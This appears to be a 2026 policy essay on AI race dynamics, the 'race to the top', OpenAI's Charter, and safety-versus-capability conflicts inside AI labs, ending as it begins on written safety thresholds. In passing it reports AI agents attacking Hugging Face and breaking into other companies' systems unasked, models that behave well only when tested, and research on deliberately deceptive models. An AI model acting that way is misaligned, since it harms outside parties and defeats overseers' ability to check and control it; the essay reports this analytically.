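*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) argues that self-interest could lead competing countries to accept a moratorium on superintelligence. In its model, the leading country keeps its better chance of winning if both countries pause. That chance is 73% when its lead is as large as the uncertainty about the technology. The leading country may therefore accept a joint pause more readily than the country behind would.

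### When knowledge changes

An unbreakable promise does harm if it turns out to be a mistake. Reiter argues that states have mostly avoided tying their hands because they fear being dragged into the wrong war. On his account, Schelling's tools are more common in theory than in practice. An AI developer might similarly promise to stop whenever a model passes a certain test, then discover that harmless models pass it too. Halac and Yared (2014), writing about limits on government spending, make the general point that a rule can't cover every situation in advance, so some discretion may be best.

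Discretion can also make policy more predictable in the long run, because people reveal what they are like when they are free to choose (Cowen, Glazer and Zajc 2000). Outsiders learn more about a developer that holds back a profitable model voluntarily than about one that had no choice. In *Dynamic commitment and imperfect policy rules*, a government that doesn't commit today can still do so tomorrow, and greater uncertainty makes it more attractive to keep the current arrangement, whether rules or discretion.

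But a developer may use uncertainty as an excuse not to stop. Suppose it loses 10 each time it stops, and stopping normally spares the public a harm of 20, but in one case in five the test is mistaken and there was no harm to prevent. A rigid rule to stop then produces an average net benefit of 6 per case, counting both the developer and the public. An impartial judge who recognised every mistake would raise this to 8 by requiring a stop only when the harm was real. But a developer that keeps the decision for itself, bears none of the harm and faces no penalty will never stop, so its discretion is worth 0. With these payoffs, the rigid rule is better than the developer's own judgement unless the test is mistaken at least half the time.

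Outsiders may not know whether they can trust a developer's judgment. Posner and Vermeule, writing about the executive branch of government, call uncertainty about its motives the basic problem. People who fear abuse will withhold powers they would otherwise gladly grant. Regulators may likewise trust a developer less if it insists on flexibility, and impose rules of their own.

Waiting for better knowledge also brings back time inconsistency. A developer finds it easiest to bind itself before it knows which model the rule will stop, and hardest when that model is ready to sell. As a compromise, the developer could be allowed to revise its rules but apply any weaker rule only to models it starts training after the change. It could then learn from its mistakes without rewriting the rule for the model it wants to release, though it would sometimes have to hold back a model under a rule it already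 knew was wrong.

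## The argument for building frontier AI while promising safety

Close rivals make a safety commitment harder to keep, and every new frontier developer is another close rival. Yet the researchers who left OpenAI over safety responded by founding a competitor, Anthropic. Dario Amodei defends that decision with what he calls the race to the top, the claim that a successful, careful developer can induce its competitors to adopt safer practices. He made the case in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) in September and in a sequel in November. It rests on five premises:

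1. Somebody will build powerful AI whether or not careful people take part.
2. A careful developer at the frontier lowers the total risk.
3. It needs frontier models, and the revenue to train them, in order to do so.
4. Its example changes what competitors do.
5. These gains are larger than the harm it does by speeding up the race.

Amodei rejects a common reading of the phrase, that Anthropic should rush to build safe AI before somebody else builds unsafe AI.

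### Whether somebody will build it anyway

In September Amodei wrote that not building AI would deprive people of its benefits or leave it to authoritarian powers. In November he called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". OpenAI had taken a similar position in *Planning for AGI and beyond*, writing that society could not and should not permanently stop the development of artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI that is generally smarter than humans).

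The premise that frontier AI will be built anyway is much stronger when applied to one company than to all of them. If Anthropic closed, OpenAI and Google would carry on, but that does not show that governments and companies acting together would fail to stop development. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Dave Karpf (2026), a critic of technology executives' manifestos, replies to the first essay by arguing that nothing about AI's future is inevitable, because regulation changes what companies find profitable.

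The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, has a more specific alternative. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) proposes that the United States pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks fail and the Chinese government seems determined to race, American developers would resume as slowly as they could without losing. Lifland accepts that a determined rival would build the technology anyway, but he disagrees with Amodei about whether to find out if China is such a rival before going further.

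Governments' first reactions supported Amodei's view. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Donald Trump refused to slow down because "whoever wins AI wins", and that China's *Global Times* called Amodei's proposal an attempt to curb Chinese AI. By November, Amodei could cite a new hotline between the two countries for reporting AI incidents, though this was far less than a pause.

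An agreement that verifiably slowed both countries would be strong evidence against the premise. The lack of such an agreement is weaker evidence for the premise, because AI companies influence what governments attempt. If a leading developer tells a president that a pause is infeasible, the president has less reason to try for one.

Whether a pause is undesirable depends partly on values. Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and Amodei feels the urgency of AI's medical benefits personally. Someone who shares all his forecasts could still accept delaying those benefits to lower the chance of catastrophe.

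### Whether a careful developer is careful enough

A careful developer lowers the risk only if its precautions work. Amodei thinks the right choices can make the risks "very small". The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz replies that Amodei has to believe this, because the strategy makes no sense otherwise. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems. But he considers even Anthropic's standards "woefully inadequate" for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.

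Much of this disagreement is about how long the safety work will take. Amodei wrote that an extra year or two, used well, could greatly reduce the risk. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years, even if AI speeds up the research. If the work takes ten years, a developer that allows two years and a rival that allows one would both end up with a system that nobody knows how to control, and the extra year would achieve little. If it takes eighteen months, the extra year could prevent a disaster.

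Nobody knows the true figure, but some evidence could emerge before a disaster. In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, without being asked to. Amodei conceded that similar, less severe incidents had happened at Anthropic. If outside evaluators found that Anthropic's models exceeded their limits as often and as badly as rivals' models did, Anthropic's claim to be more careful would look weak. If incidents became rarer as models became more capable, that would be some evidence against Lifland's view, though a model that can recognise a test might behave well only during tests.

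Amodei also wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe it could not build AI safely. He didn't specify what finding would convince it of this, so outsiders can't tell whether the company has reached that point.

### Why a careful developer would need the best models

Amodei's scientific argument is that researchers have to study the kind of system they are worried about. He thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because models then could not act coherently in the world or deceive people to any significant degree. He compares studying their alignment to "trying to study the psychology of humans by performing experiments on bacteria", and calls today's models an "almost endless gold mine" for safety research.

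In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI argued that it had to be at the cutting edge of AI capabilities to influence how AGI affects society, because policy work and safety advocacy alone would be insufficient.

Amodei's argument supports access to frontier models more than it supports building them. An embedded evaluator can study a company's newest model without training another, and Amodei wants every frontier developer to admit such evaluators. A company that builds its own models has the advantage that it can change how it trains them and see what happens, but it doesn't need to be in the lead. Amodei grants in a footnote that the race to the top still works for a company that is behind, though less powerfully, and Mowshowitz cites this against him. If competitors kept copying a developer after it fell behind, or if the important safety discoveries came from people using year-old models, the case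 for staying at the front would be weaker.

A company that must earn money to do safety work can also come to treat the money as the goal. Karpf believes Amodei's concern is genuine but secondary to his commercial ambitions, since he wasn't worried enough to delay selling shares. Amodei answers that Anthropic has often given up revenue or "substantial chunks" of its lead for its mission. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic sometimes accepts a short-term disadvantage to do the right thing, sometimes doesn't, and sometimes has little choice.

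### Safety research that improves the product

Some critics think that safety researchers at these companies do more harm than good. Remmelt Ellen makes this case against working at OpenAI, Anthropic or DeepMind (Ellen, *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research*). He argues that techniques for inspecting and aligning models also help engineers turn those models into products, and that research on dangerous abilities can give other people ideas for building them. A visible safety team also helps a company recruit idealistic researchers, lobby politicians and attract customers.

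The best-known example of a technique that served both safety and capability is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements about which of two outputs is better. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, including Amodei, published an influential version in 2017. OpenAI presented it as a step towards safe AI and later used the technique to train ChatGPT. In the company's own tests, people preferred the answers of a model trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger. The technique also taught models to refuse some harmful requests.

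80,000 Hours, which advises people on careers that do good, replied to Ellen that a job at one of these companies can be the best step for some people, even if the job isn't in safety. It has also argued that the line between safety and capability research is very fuzzy, and that much of the work that makes models more useful probably doesn't make them more dangerous. Another commenter pointed out that if a safety-minded researcher turns a job down, someone less worried will take it and shift the company's shared beliefs in that direction. Ellen thinks this considers only one person's choice. If a whole community stopped recommending these jobs, he argues, many more people would see that something was wrong.

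In *Planning for AGI and beyond*, OpenAI defended combining capability and safety work. It argued that releasing successively more powerful systems gives society time to adapt and lets developers learn about safety from useful products while the stakes are still low. The argument is weaker for a system that could cause irreversible harm the first time it fails.

Neither Ellen nor his critics measured the effect they were arguing about. To settle the question for a particular technique, someone would have to estimate how much sooner the next generation of models arrived because of it and how much harm it prevented.

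The dispute also affects how to interpret the "race to the top", in which Amodei expects other companies to adopt safety techniques once Anthropic publishes them. Companies will most readily adopt the techniques that improve their products, which are also the most likely to speed up capability gains. So a technique can spread quickly through the industry without lowering the total risk.

### Whether competitors follow

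Amodei's main evidence that responsible practices spread between companies comes from recruitment. Anthropic has recruited thousands of people, many of whom joined because of a particular responsible practice. He asks them to tell the companies they turned down that this practice was the reason. He writes that once a few candidates have done this, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He has sometimes seen a similar effect with customers and the media.

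The mechanism is plausible because skilled researchers are scarce and companies compete hard for them. But the account comes from Anthropic's chief executive, who doesn't identify X or the companies. Mowshowitz likes the dynamic but worries that it may mislead. A candidate who wants to fit in at Anthropic has a reason to praise X whether or not it affected the decision to join, and other companies may then overestimate how much recruits care about it. It is also easier for a company to be "much more interested" in a practice than to adopt it.

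OpenAI's response to the September essay is a better test because outsiders could see it. Alberto recounts that soon after Amodei committed Anthropic to admitting embedded evaluators, Sam Altman announced that OpenAI would do the same. The timing fits Amodei's theory, but OpenAI had other reasons to act. Its agents had just attacked Hugging Face, and Altman said that pacing had been a primary topic at OpenAI in recent weeks, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. OpenAI had also raised the idea of pacing before the essay, suggesting in *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) that developers might agree to limit the growth of frontier capability to a certain rate per year.

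Rivals copying Anthropic's expensive safety practices would be better evidence of its influence than rivals copying its cheap ones. If they follow Anthropic when a practice is cheap or popular with customers, but keep their release dates when it delays a model, its example has little influence. Competitors may also copy a careful developer when it loosens its safety practices. Anthropic's conditional commitments, for example, give rivals an excuse to attach conditions to theirs.

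The leading companies no longer rely on example alone. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September at a "real competitive cost", and complained of making major safety decisions without knowing whether rivals followed comparable standards (NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026)). It wants shared standards so that more cautious companies are not at a disadvantage, according to Mint's *‘People must remain in control of future’*. Amodei now wants legislation. This is consistent with his theory, because he had always accepted that commercial competition also drives a race to the bottom, but it suggests that he doesn't expect the race to the top to prevail by itself.

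### Whether the gains exceed the acceleration

Amodei admits that leading the field also accelerates it, which he calls "a real tension" in the strategy. Mowshowitz takes this to mean that Anthropic is running two races at once, one to superintelligence and one to the top, and drawing its competitors into both. He thinks this is a bad trade-off if the top isn't safe enough.

Some acceleration has probably happened already. According to Reuters' *Anthropic v. OpenAI* (2026), the generative AI boom might not have arrived so quickly without the rivalry between Anthropic and OpenAI, though this is a journalistic judgement, not a measurement. OpenAI's founders had also wanted a safer alternative to an existing leader, Google. In Armstrong and colleagues' model of an AI race, adding a team usually increases the danger.

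An invented example shows how the two effects combine. Suppose existing developers would build a system with a 20% chance of causing a disaster. A careful developer joins them. It has a one-in-three chance of building the system first, and its version would have a 10% chance of causing a disaster.

| Situation | Careful developer's risk | Others' risk | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| No careful developer | – | 20% | 20% |
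| It joins and nothing else changes | 10% | 20% | 16.7% |
| Its example makes others safer | 10% | 17% | 14.7% |
| Faster racing adds 4 points for everyone | 14% | 21% | 18.7% |
| Faster racing adds 6 points for everyone | 16% | 23% | 20.7% |

The developer does good as long as the faster race adds less than about 5.3 percentage points to the risk. The total also depends on the first premise. Suppose governments would have had a 30% chance of stopping everyone, and the careful developer's success removed this chance. The risk without the developer would then have been 14%, and joining would have been a mistake even if it didn't speed up the race.

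The effects can also be compared by how much they delay or speed up the automation of AI research. Amodei wants a law that would make developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to improve future ones. Lifland estimates that such a rule, applied to every improvement from January 2027, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, with high uncertainty. Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait, which Lifland expects would gain about two weeks if it lasted throughout the period of rapid progress. If competition from Anthropic has brought automated AI research forward by more than two months, even the proposed law would not make up for that.

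Amodei could reply that some months are worth more than others. If researchers could learn little from the models of 2023, losing a month then did little harm, while a month gained in 2027 could be very valuable. This argument is reasonable for laboratory research but less convincing for legislation and diplomacy, which governments could have begun without waiting for better models.

The claim that the gains exceed the harm is empirical in principle, but testing it requires comparing the real world with one in which Anthropic never existed. Amodei believes the company's track record validates the strategy. The record can show what Anthropic gave up and what its rivals adopted, but not how fast AI would have advanced without it. His case would be weaker if evidence showed that Anthropic's releases regularly made rivals release their own models sooner, while its safety practices spread only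 slowly.

### OpenAI's promise to stop competing

OpenAI's 2018 Charter offered a remedy for the acceleration problem. OpenAI worried that late-stage AGI development would become a race without time for adequate precautions, so it promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. The Charter defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. It left the details to case-by-case agreements, but suggested that a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

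The Charter's commitment went further than the race to the top, because OpenAI would have given up its own lead. Under the Charter, OpenAI would also consider its mission fulfilled if its work helped others build safe AGI. But OpenAI kept the right to judge whether a rival was value-aligned and how close it was to building AGI. Companies seldom think a competitor is as careful as they are, and forecasts would probably still be in dispute two years before AGI was built.

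OpenAI seems to have dropped the promise in practice without publicly withdrawing it. In April 2026, *Our principles* (Altman, 2026) listed five principles for the company's work and didn't include the promise. Altman committed to being transparent about when, how and why OpenAI's principles change, but he didn't explain the omission. Euronews (2026) compared the new principles with the Charter and reported that OpenAI would no longer step aside. In June, OpenAI (2026) described its work as guided by the five newer principles, but it still had the Charter on its website later that month.

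The closest thing to a replacement is Altman's expectation that OpenAI will sometimes need to work with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further. OpenAI could return to competing once that collaboration ended. In *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November 2026), OpenAI argued that competition drives progress and helps to prevent a concentration of power. It also declared, as NDTV Profit reported, that it would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control over the future. OpenAI could keep that promise while competing with Anthropic through the last stage of development, which the Charter was meant to prevent.

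## Conflict inside AI companies

Few of the AI industry's best-known disputes fit the split that journalists often describe, between people who want safety and people who want capability, and some were mostly about other things. If companies were split this way, the two sides would look like rival units by the four tests, with separate leaders and budgets and the power to block each other.

The best evidence is documents from the time and sworn testimony, most of which concerns OpenAI because Elon Musk sued the company. Much of the rest comes from anonymous staff or the recollections of people who now work for competitors. An agreement with OpenAI also allegedly put former employees at risk of losing shares they had already earned if they criticised the company, according to TechRepublic's *Some Generative AI Company Employees Pen Letter Wanting ‘Right to Warn’*. Altman promised in May 2024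 to change the agreement. The silence of people who left before then doesn't show that they were content.

### The researchers who left to found Anthropic

On 29 December 2020 OpenAI announced that Dario Amodei, its vice-president of research, was leaving. The company said he and a handful of colleagues were planning a project that would probably focus less on products and more on research. The announcement didn't mention a dispute.

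Anthropic's founders later said they left OpenAI to build a safety-first company from the ground up, according to Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn't destroy humanity*, which adds that OpenAI declined to comment. In a 2024 podcast interview, Amodei said it is unproductive to argue with somebody else's vision, and better to leave with people you trust and pursue your own. These recollections come from people whose company benefits from the story, though nothing in OpenAI's announcement contradicts their account.

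The departing group had also helped advance OpenAI's capabilities. Amodei, one of the people most worried about the risks, had led the work on GPT-2 and GPT-3, the language models that came before ChatGPT. The journalist Karen Hao reports in *Empire of AI* (2025) that he wanted OpenAI to scale up its models as fast as possible but not release them immediately. By her account, he wanted to train GPT-3 on all 10,000 chips of a new Microsoft supercomputer, while some colleagues preferred to scale up more gradually.

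This was a priority conflict, because the same people pursued both goals and disagreed with their colleagues about how to combine them. OpenAI's leaders could settle the disagreement, and those who didn't like the result could resign. The dispute came to resemble one between rival units only after those who left had founded Anthropic, when each side had its own leaders, staff and money, and no chief executive had authority over both.

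### The board dismisses Altman

On 17 November 2023, four of the six members of OpenAI's board removed Sam Altman as chief executive. Their statement said he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board". More than 700 of about 770 employees then signed a letter threatening to follow him to Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, signed it too, although he had voted to remove Altman. Altman returned as chief executive within five days.

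The sworn evidence suggests that the directors acted mainly because of concerns about Altman's conduct, though many people assumed they wanted to slow down dangerous research. In a deposition for Musk's lawsuit in October 2025, Sutskever testified that he had sent the independent directors a 52-page memo accusing Altman of lying and of setting executives against each other. He had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year. Much of his material came from another executive, Mira Murati, so he had often not witnessed what he described.

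According to OpenAI's March 2024 summary of an outside law firm's review, the board removed Altman because of a breakdown in trust, not because of concerns about product safety or the pace of development. But OpenAI wrote the summary after Altman had returned, and it did not publish the full review. Helen Toner, one of the directors who removed him, said in May 2024 that Altman had several times given the board inaccurate information about OpenAI's safety processes.

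These accounts can be reconciled. Directors who can't trust what a chief executive tells them can't check whether the company is keeping its safety promises, even if they don't object to its current research. These directors may have distrusted their chief executive on safety, among other subjects, but acted when they did for another reason.

This case fits neither pattern by the four tests. The board was Altman's superior and had no programme competing with his for money. It had the formal authority to dismiss him but could not make the decision last, because the staff could leave together and Microsoft was ready to hire them. Many employees also stood to lose money because they had expected to sell some of their shares. The staff used the threat of resignations to get their chief executive back, though the same kind of threat can also hold a company to a safety promise.

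### What the Musk trial settled

Musk co-founded OpenAI and gave it $38 million. He sued in 2024, accusing its leaders of betraying a shared plan to keep it a nonprofit. After a three-week trial, a jury found on 18 May 2026 that he had sued too late. The judge adopted that finding and dismissed his claims (Associated Press' *Federal court rejects Elon Musk's claims against OpenAI* (2026)). His lawyer announced an appeal.

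The jurors did not rule on the merits, as Gulf News' *Statute of limitations* (2026) points out, so the verdict does not show whether OpenAI kept to its mission. Each side has claimed more than the verdict shows. OpenAI's lawyer told reporters that the jurors had found the suit to be an "after-the-fact contrivance". Musk argued that the directors who dismissed Altman in 2023 had noticed the same deceptive conduct he was complaining about.

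The trial's evidence may be more useful to historians than its verdict. *Musk loses case against OpenAI* (Gold and Delouya, 2026) reports that Sutskever testified and that the two sides submitted hundreds of pages of private emails, texts and meeting notes, along with the diaries of Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. Much of the testimony was about who would control the company. Musk and Altman had both wanted to be chief executive in its early years, and Altman testified that Musk's attempts to gain more control had worried him. Musk left in 2018 after his co-founders refused to give him control.

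A founder can want control because he thinks the others will be careless with a dangerous technology, or because he wants to run the company. Both men gave the first kind of reason, and each now runs a company that competes with the other's. Their contest for control wasn't a conflict between rival units, because neither led a separate part of OpenAI, and it wasn't a conflict over priorities either.

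### Superalignment and its chips

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. Sutskever and Jan Leike led it, and OpenAI gave it four years. The company promised to dedicate 20% of the computing power it had "secured to date" to the problem over that period.

The wording made the promise smaller than it sounded, because "to date" fixed the amount in July 2023. Suppose that OpenAI had 100 units of computing power at that time, reserved 20 of them for safety, and doubled its total every year:

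| Year of the promise | OpenAI's total | Reserved for the team | Team's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 20 | 20% |
| 2 | 200 | 20 | 10% |
| 3 | 400 | 20 | 5% |
| 4 | 800 | 20 | 2.5% |

OpenAI could have kept its promise even if safety's share fell by seven-eighths. It could also have done so by giving the team very little in the first three years and a great deal in the fourth, so an outsider could not have said before July 2027 that the company had broken the promise.

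The team didn't get its chips in the first year either, according to about six unnamed people cited by *Fortune* in May 2024. They said that the team never received anything close to 20% and that OpenAI's leaders repeatedly turned down its requests. When Leike resigned that month, he wrote publicly that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about its core priorities for some time, that his team had sometimes struggled for compute, and that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". Altman replied that Leike was right that the company had a lot more to do.

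Leike's posts are better evidence than the anonymous reports because he led the team, wrote at the time and risked his reputation by making the claim. However, he gave no figures, and he joined Anthropic less than two weeks later. Some of the shortage also has an innocent explanation. ChatGPT was growing so fast that OpenAI temporarily stopped accepting new paying subscribers in November 2023, so other teams were probably short of chips too. But a promise to reserve computing power is only useful when computing power is scarce.

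Superalignment came closer to being a rival unit than any other safety group at OpenAI. It had its own mission, two senior leaders and, on paper, its own resources. It failed the third test because it could not block a release or get its chips without someone else's approval. It also failed the fourth, because Altman and his executives could settle any dispute between the team and the product staff. NASA's safety staff were in a similar position before the *Columbia* accident.

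Sutskever left in the same week as Leike, and OpenAI dissolved the team and moved its remaining members into other research groups. This could have helped in some ways, since researchers who work beside the people building the models hear about problems sooner. But it also left no single leader who would keep track of refused requests for chips and resign if there were too many.

Safety at OpenAI again has a publicly identifiable leader in Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems. It isn't publicly clear whether Jain could have blocked GPT-6.1 Astra herself or only advised Altman to, or whether her budget is protected from the product teams. A spokesperson has said that the company adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models*. Jain's staff have something close to a veto if they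 decide when a model has met those requirements, but the requirements are closer to advice if the product managers decide.

### Google's two laboratories

Google Brain and DeepMind were the clearest case of rival units in the industry, though their rivalry had little to do with safety. Google started Google Brain, a research group, in 2011 and bought DeepMind, a London company, in 2014. It funded both for nine years. Each had its own leaders, researchers and culture, and by 2022 each had built its own large language models.

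Google Brain and DeepMind competed for the same chips. Hao reports that Jeff Dean, who ran Google's research division, urged his staff to pool their projects' computing power and train one giant model, but that Google's leaders didn't take up the idea until ChatGPT frightened them. Funding several overlapping programmes resembles the result of logrolling, but there is no evidence that Brain and DeepMind traded support for each other's projects. It could also have been sensible while nobody knew which approach would work.

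In April 2023 Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, merged Google Brain and DeepMind into Google DeepMind, led by DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis. Pichai wrote that this would "significantly accelerate our progress in AI". The combined laboratory released the first Gemini models that December. Pichai could merge the two labs by announcing it once he thought the duplication was too wasteful, while Japan's army and navy had no superior who would merge them.

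Safety did play a part in a different dispute at Google. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in 2021 that DeepMind's founders had spent years asking for a more independent legal structure, partly because they thought no single company should control very powerful AI. Google refused. This dispute was between DeepMind and its owner, and would have existed even without Brain.

Merging two units works well when they duplicate each other's work. Merging a safety unit with a capability unit would end the disputes between them, but would replace those disputes with a priority conflict within the merged unit.

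### The same people at Anthropic

Amodei describes Anthropic as a company where everyone holds both goals, capability and safety. In his September 2026 essay, he wrote that he, his co-founders and his employees had grappled together with the risks and benefits of AI since the company began. A chief executive would like outsiders to believe this, but some of it can be checked against what people at the company do.

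Jared Kaplan has worked on both AI capability and safety. He led research, published in 2020, which showed how predictably language models improve with more data and computing power and encouraged companies to build larger ones. At Anthropic, a Vox reporter watched him lead a meeting of the alignment team, where Evan Hubinger described a plan to train a model to deceive its users and then test whether standard training would remove the deception. Kaplan warned him not to assume the answer. In October 2024 Anthropic put Kaplan, who was also its chief science officer, in charge of its safety framework. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board criticised a similar combination of duties at NASA.

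Anthropic has separate safety staff, and in February 2025 they had enough power to delay a model release. Members of the safety team warned Amodei that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which the company was about to release, might help people make biological weapons. Rivals were rushing out their own models, and Amodei was closing an investment round that valued Anthropic at more than $61 billion, but he told the team to take the time it needed. After nearly a week of tests, the team concluded that the model was less capable than they had feared, and Anthropic released it slightly late. Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025) took this account from Bloomberg. Amodei told Bloomberg that the decision was painful.

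The safety team raised the alarm and Amodei decided, without anyone having to bargain. This is how a priority conflict works when it goes well. The case was also easy, because the delay lasted days and the test results were what the sales staff wanted. It would be more informative to know what Amodei would have done if the team had asked for a three-month delay.

Jacob Coxon, who did pretraining research (the first and largest stage of building a model) at both OpenAI and Anthropic, is less impressed by shared concern. In his resignation statement, which Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi* translated into Turkish, he wrote that many people at OpenAI had not really taken in the risks. He thought people at Anthropic understood the risks well but were racing anyway because they believed nobody else would act responsibly. This is one man's impression of thousands of colleagues. If he is right,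 though, Anthropic has the weakness that the NASA cases suggest, where a unit can sincerely value safety and still settle the conflict the same way each time.

Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company, and Amodei have since argued about whether it does. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by thezvi, lists the examples each of them gives. Calvin's include $500 billion of computing deals, a team designing Anthropic's own chips, and heavy spending on using AI to speed up AI research. Amodei's include delaying a model called Mythos, refusing to sell to companies based in China, and supporting export controls. Thezvi accepts that Amodei's choices were expensive but suspects that other considerations forced some of them. As chief executive, Amodei is responsible for the decisions on both lists, as one would expect in a priority conflict. If Anthropic had separate leaders for safety and capability, critics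 would probably name the one they blamed.

### Moving engineers to safety work

In November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic had moved dozens of technical employees to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. They came mainly from three teams that make models more capable or run them:

- **Pretraining** builds a new model from a very large body of data.
- **Reinforcement learning** improves the model by letting it attempt tasks and rewarding success.
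- **Inference** makes the finished model run quickly and cheaply for users.

Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reported that more than 100 further employees were moving, including some senior technical team leaders. Mynavi News adds that the first group had moved over the previous few months. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* also covered the transfers. All three reports are based on Amodei's own essay, so they count as one source.

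The transfers are good evidence on the second test. If pretraining had been a rival unit, its leaders would have fought to keep their engineers or demanded something in return. There is no sign that they did, although outsiders might not hear about a dispute like that for years. Staff moved between goals because the company's leaders wanted them to.

Anthropic was transferring engineers to safety work after a summer in which AI agents, including its own, had broken into other companies' systems. Managers can easily reverse such transfers. Amodei announced a delay to the next model at the same time and said that no incident had prompted it. But sequential attention, in which a company pursues its goals one at a time, would produce the same pattern. Counting how many of the engineers are still in safety jobs six months after the next model's release would help show whether the change is lasting.

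The transfers may be small compared with the whole company, since Anthropic has recruited thousands of people. They are probably a larger share of the few people who can train frontier models, and senior team leaders are hard to replace by hiring. Some of the work protects Anthropic's model weights and research secrets from theft, which a company that cared only about profit would also want. Research into whether a model is deceiving its users is less obviously profitable, so it would be useful to know how many of the engineers went to each kind of work.

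The timing makes the announcement a little more credible. Anthropic's market value had by then fallen from $2 trillion on its first day of trading to around $1.3 trillion, according to Scripps News, and executives who feared their shareholders might have kept every engineer on the next product. But the founders can't be outvoted, and the first transfers began before the shares were on sale.

Engineers who move from building models to checking them bring knowledge that outsiders lack. Someone who designed reinforcement learning tasks knows which ones a model could pass by cheating. These engineers may also bring their old team's assumptions.

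### The staff letter of July 2026

On 28 July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of frontier developers signed a petition called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to create international tools for slowing AI development if it began to advance beyond human control (Axios' *AI's manifesto war*). thezvi explains in *The Pacing of the Frontier* that the petition calls for the ability to slow down later, which is different from the immediate pause some people wanted.

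The signatories agreed on less than their number suggests. Drake Thomas of Anthropic put the chance of an outcome about as bad as human extinction at roughly 40%, though he stressed that his numbers were very approximate. He thought the letter's talk of realising AI's potential missed the more urgent point, which was to avoid killing a lot of people. Dean Ball, a policy writer who also signed, had in mind a temporary slowdown to a pace still much faster than today's. Both could sign because the letter did not specify a speed or a date, an approach similar to that of the local politicians Brunsson described.

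Altman told reporters that OpenAI's own researchers had helped to shape the letter, and he had been talking to the White House about building the same kind of tools. He would be unlikely to take credit for the letter if it came from a faction hostile to him, so it probably wasn't an attempt by the safety side of the industry to organise against its employers.

Supporters spread across several companies also have a different kind of power from a faction inside one. A faction can ask its own managers for chips, a later release date or a seat at a meeting, and threaten to leave if they refuse. Leike could leave OpenAI for a company he preferred, but a researcher who thinks the whole industry is moving too fast can't solve that problem by changing employers. And 1,200 people could be a small minority at each company, whereas about nine in ten OpenAI employees signed the letter that brought Altman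 back.

An employee movement across companies can make it easier for them all to slow down together. Employees can reasonably want a rule for every company while opposing a pause at their own company alone. Asking the government to act also avoids a legal problem. Executives feared that competition law might forbid the companies to agree on a pause among themselves, according to two people who spoke to The Irish Times (*‘Gambling with our lives’*, 2026).

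Geoffrey Irving, a safety researcher who has worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, rejects part of this reasoning. He argued that the situation had become so dangerous that capability research at a frontier developer was no longer rational for anyone, whatever others did. If one person or company stopped, it would also be easier for the rest to stop. If he is right, employees could achieve more by refusing to do capability research at a single company than by petitioning the US government.

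After Coxon resigned in September, staff at several companies talked in encrypted chats and at private dinners, and some urged their executives to pause, according to The Irish Times. One group called itself the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff. Later in the year, Axios spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with discussions at OpenAI and Anthropic. Some thought the problems with unreleased models could still be fixed, while others wanted to stop training new ones, according to Business Today's *'Stop training new models'*. Almost all of these people were anonymous, so outsiders can't tell whether they work on safety, capability or both. If most of the critics turned out to work in separate safety teams, that would strengthen the case for rival units, though Coxon, the best-known critic, worked on capability.

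### Which cases fit

| Case | Closest fit | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Departures from OpenAI, 2020–21 | Priority conflict | The people who worried about the models were also scaling them up |
| Altman's dismissal, 2023 | Neither | A board lost trust in the chief executive it supervised |
| Musk against OpenAI | Neither | Founders competed for control of the whole company |
| Superalignment | Partly rival units | It had its own leaders and a promised budget, but no veto |
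| Google Brain and DeepMind | Rival units | Both had leaders, staff and budgets, but both pursued capability |
| Anthropic | Priority conflict | The same leaders decide on both goals and can move staff between them |
| "Pacing the Frontier" | Neither | Its signatories worked for competitors and wanted government action |

None of these cases involved a safety unit and a capability unit of equal power, like Japan's army and navy. OpenAI's Superalignment team came closest, but it was the weaker side and lost its chips and then its leaders within a year. Snyder's theory applies only when two parties can each refuse, so it explains little about how these companies treat safety. Holmstrom and Milgrom's worker and NASA's managers are closer comparisons because they also had to serve two goals at once.

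## Written safety thresholds and their revision

People responsible for both capability and safety can settle every conflict in favour of the next release without noticing the pattern. A written threshold is supposed to prevent this by fixing the decision before anyone has a finished model to sell. Most safety frameworks rely on if-then commitments, which are promises to have stated safeguards in place or stop work if a model reaches a stated capability.

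Anthropic published the first framework of this kind, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023.

### From a capability to a decision

An if-then commitment about biological weapons works roughly like this:

1. The developer names a dangerous capability, such as helping someone with an undergraduate science degree to make a weapon that could cause a catastrophe.
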